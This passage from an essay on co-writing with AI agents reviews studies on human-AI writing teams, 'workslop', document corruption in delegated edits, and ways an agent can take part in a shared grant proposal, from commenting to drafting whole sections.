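Showing co-authors what each person asked an AI to do may also help. *Show Me Your Prompts!* (2026) found that people writing in shared editors valued the awareness they gained from seeing their co-authors' prompts, though they also saw drawbacks. If Marta could see Olek's prompt, she could check that he had asked for "clearer wording" and not for free travel.

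### A partner that needs no social upkeep

Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* tested an agent that could edit the text directly. In October 2024, 2,234 people spent 40 minutes writing advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The researchers randomly paired each person with another person or with an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, write text and choose or generate images, but it couldn't submit an advertisement. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI until the end, though nearly everyone with an AI partner had guessed.

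People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits. They had partly switched from writing to giving instructions.

| Average | Two people | One person and an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Advertisements per team | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Share of the text written by the partner | 50% | 58% |

In one experiment, people paired with an AI produced 50% more advertisements per person than people paired with each other, but a team of two people still produced more in total than a person and an AI. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much more a person produces with an AI than alone. Both members of a two-person team had to confirm each advertisement before submitting it, while a person with an AI could decide alone. Some of the gain per person may therefore come from not needing a colleague's approval, which people writing a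 joint proposal would still need.

Independent raters scored the AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. The AI teams' texts were also more similar to one another. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, which displayed them 4.9 million times. They found no overall difference between the two kinds of team in clicks, cost per click or the time people spent reading the report.

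Ju and Aral estimate that the AI teams' better text raised the click rate by about 1%, from roughly 1,400 clicks per million displays to about 15 more. The estimate relies on a statistical link between ratings and clicks, so it is weaker evidence than the overall comparison.

People working with an AI sent a larger share of instructions, suggestions and plans than people working with another person. They could ask for a fifth version of a headline without worrying about whether the AI was tired or offended. Human pairs also exchanged courtesies. In one pair, someone apologised for going to get coffee, and their partner told them to take their time.

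Among human pairs, people who sent a larger share of social and emotional messages produced more advertisements, so friendly talk isn't necessarily wasted. In AI teams, a larger share of such messages was associated with lower ratings. These are correlations, so a manager can't assume that telling people to chat more or less would change the results.

Disagreement can also be useful. Ju and Aral suggest that human pairs had better images because both partners had to agree on them. When an AI gives way immediately, the person saves time but may miss a good objection.

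The agent is the only collaborator on the grant proposal whose working relationships need no upkeep, so Olek can delete its sentence without explanation. But if the agent has replaced Marta's sentence, she may be annoyed, and Olek will have to deal with it. The agent should therefore treat her text as carefully as a considerate colleague would, by explaining its edits and asking before it changes anything she has settled.

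### Work that moves from author to reader

Writing a page used to take much longer than reading it, so authors had a good reason to be brief. With an agent, Olek can produce four pages in less time than it takes to read them.

Suppose Olek used to spend two hours on a one-page section, which each colleague read in 5 minutes. Now he spends 5 minutes on four pages, and each colleague needs 50 minutes to read them and check claims that he hasn't checked. With two readers, the team's total time falls from 130 minutes to 105. With three, it rises from 135 to 155. Olek saves almost two hours in either case.

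*AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to advance a task. The article draws on an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, which the company BetterUp ran with the Stanford Social Media Lab in September 2025. About 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and they estimated each case took almost two hours to deal with.

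The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* reports that workslop costs an estimated $186 per worker per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The researchers calculated this from respondents' own salaries and time estimates. But $186 a month for 10,000 people would be $22.3 million a year, so the two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the roughly 41% who had received workslop.

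AI didn't add most of that time either. BetterUp's Alex Liebscher told Jacobs in *Stop the workslop* that the two hours were about 20 minutes more than the reader would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. On that basis, the extra cost is about a sixth of the published figure, or $32 a month for each person affected. The figure also leaves out any time the sender saved. If the sender saved half an hour, the two people spent less time in total, though the reader still had more to do.

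BetterUp sells workplace coaching and software. Its *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* presents the costs alongside the company's platform, which BetterUp says turns spending on AI into better performance. The company therefore has an interest in reporting high costs, but that doesn't make the survey wrong.

The paper *Workslop* reports a representative survey of 962 American desk workers. Of these, 38% had received workslop, which they estimated took up about 3.4 hours of their time a month, and 52.7% admitted sending some. Sending it was more common among people who trusted AI highly, had little control over how they used it, or worked where employees didn't feel safe to speak up. These figures are self-reported, so a stronger test would measure how long the author and readers spend on the same documents.

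Receiving workslop also made people see their colleagues as less trustworthy and reliable. *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) describes an employee who gave up hope of promotion after getting a performance review that reused parts of their own self-evaluation. The article, whose second author is BetterUp's chief executive, mainly blames managers who tell overworked staff to use AI without explaining what for. If Marta loses trust in Olek's sections, she will start checking all of them, including the ones he wrote carefully himself.

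### Four ways for an agent to take part

How much work an agent leaves for others depends partly on what it may do to the text.

| What the agent does | Who must review it | When it fits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | The passage's author | Settled compromises, unfinished passages, doubtful facts | Attention, and somebody still has to make the change |
| Suggests a tracked change | The passage's author, plus everyone who agreed to it if it is settled | Small improvements to finished text | A decision on every change |
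| Edits directly | The passage's author, afterwards | Corrections that are easy to check and undo, such as date formats | Errors that nobody is looking for |
| Drafts a whole section | The person responsible for the section, then whoever answers for the whole text | A section nobody has started, once the authors agree what it should contain | A long check, less of the authors' own voice, and a poorer fit with the rest |

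A comment is the safest choice for the travel sentence. The agent could write, "This is hard to follow. Is the limit of ten speakers deliberate?" Marta can answer in one word, and the compromise stays in place. It helps to attach such comments to the passage they concern. In *DocuTeam* (2026), people who discussed specific parts of a document with AI agents used an average of 12.3 messages from the discussions in their final text, versus 9 with the comparison version. They also found the AI's ideas easier to apply.

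With a tracked change, Marta would see a line through "up to ten". But if the draft also contained 200 corrected commas, she might accept all the changes at once. The agent could list changes to numbers, promises and names separately so that she reads those first.

Direct editing saves the most time when it goes well, but mistakes can pile up unnoticed. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using documents from 52 fields. They asked a model to make an edit and then reverse it, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into files by expense type and then merging them. A perfect editor would restore the original document.

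The best three models had lost or corrupted 3% to 6% of the content after one such round trip, and about 25% on average after ten. The errors were few but severe, so a quick look could miss them. The edits were harder than fixing commas, nobody checked the documents between steps, and the models date from early 2026. Newer models may do much better, but a team should still keep the old version and have the agent list what it changed.

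When an agent drafts a whole section, the co-authors may end up with a text that none of them would have written. In another experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use an AI. Those who had it write much of the text felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were as satisfied with them as people who wrote without AI. Their essays were 69% more likely to take a neutral position. Participants chose how much to use the AI, so those with weaker opinions may have used it more.

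People may also be less motivated to review a draft than to write one. A survey experiment in Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* found that people saw less meaning in a task and put in less effort when they thought AI had done the creative part. Lower effort would matter most for a whole section, which needs the most careful review of the four.

Even a well-written section can be wrong for the document. Weiss (2026) argues in *Human-AI Collaboration* that handing one part of a job to an AI makes that part more efficient but means it no longer fits the whole. Suppose the agent drafts the proposal's section on evaluation and promises to survey all the participants six months after the conference. The idea is sensible, and someone who reads only that section will find nothing wrong with it, but the budget has no money for a survey and the project ends after three months.

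As a remedy, Weiss proposes reviewing the part against the goal of the whole and then adapting it to its surroundings. He thinks people have to keep doing this because each new handoff recreates the problem. His paper presents an argument but no experiment, and he assumes the user is an expert who can judge the result.

This check uses up some of the time the agent saved. If Olek saves two hours on the section and Ruth spends 40 minutes comparing it with the aims, budget and timetable, the team still saves 80 minutes. If the agent keeps rewriting the section and Ruth has to repeat the whole check each time, the saving is gone after the third check. The agent can reduce her work by reading the other sections before it writes, and by giving her a list of every promise in its draft with the budget line that pays for it. The survey would then appear on the list with no budget line beside it.
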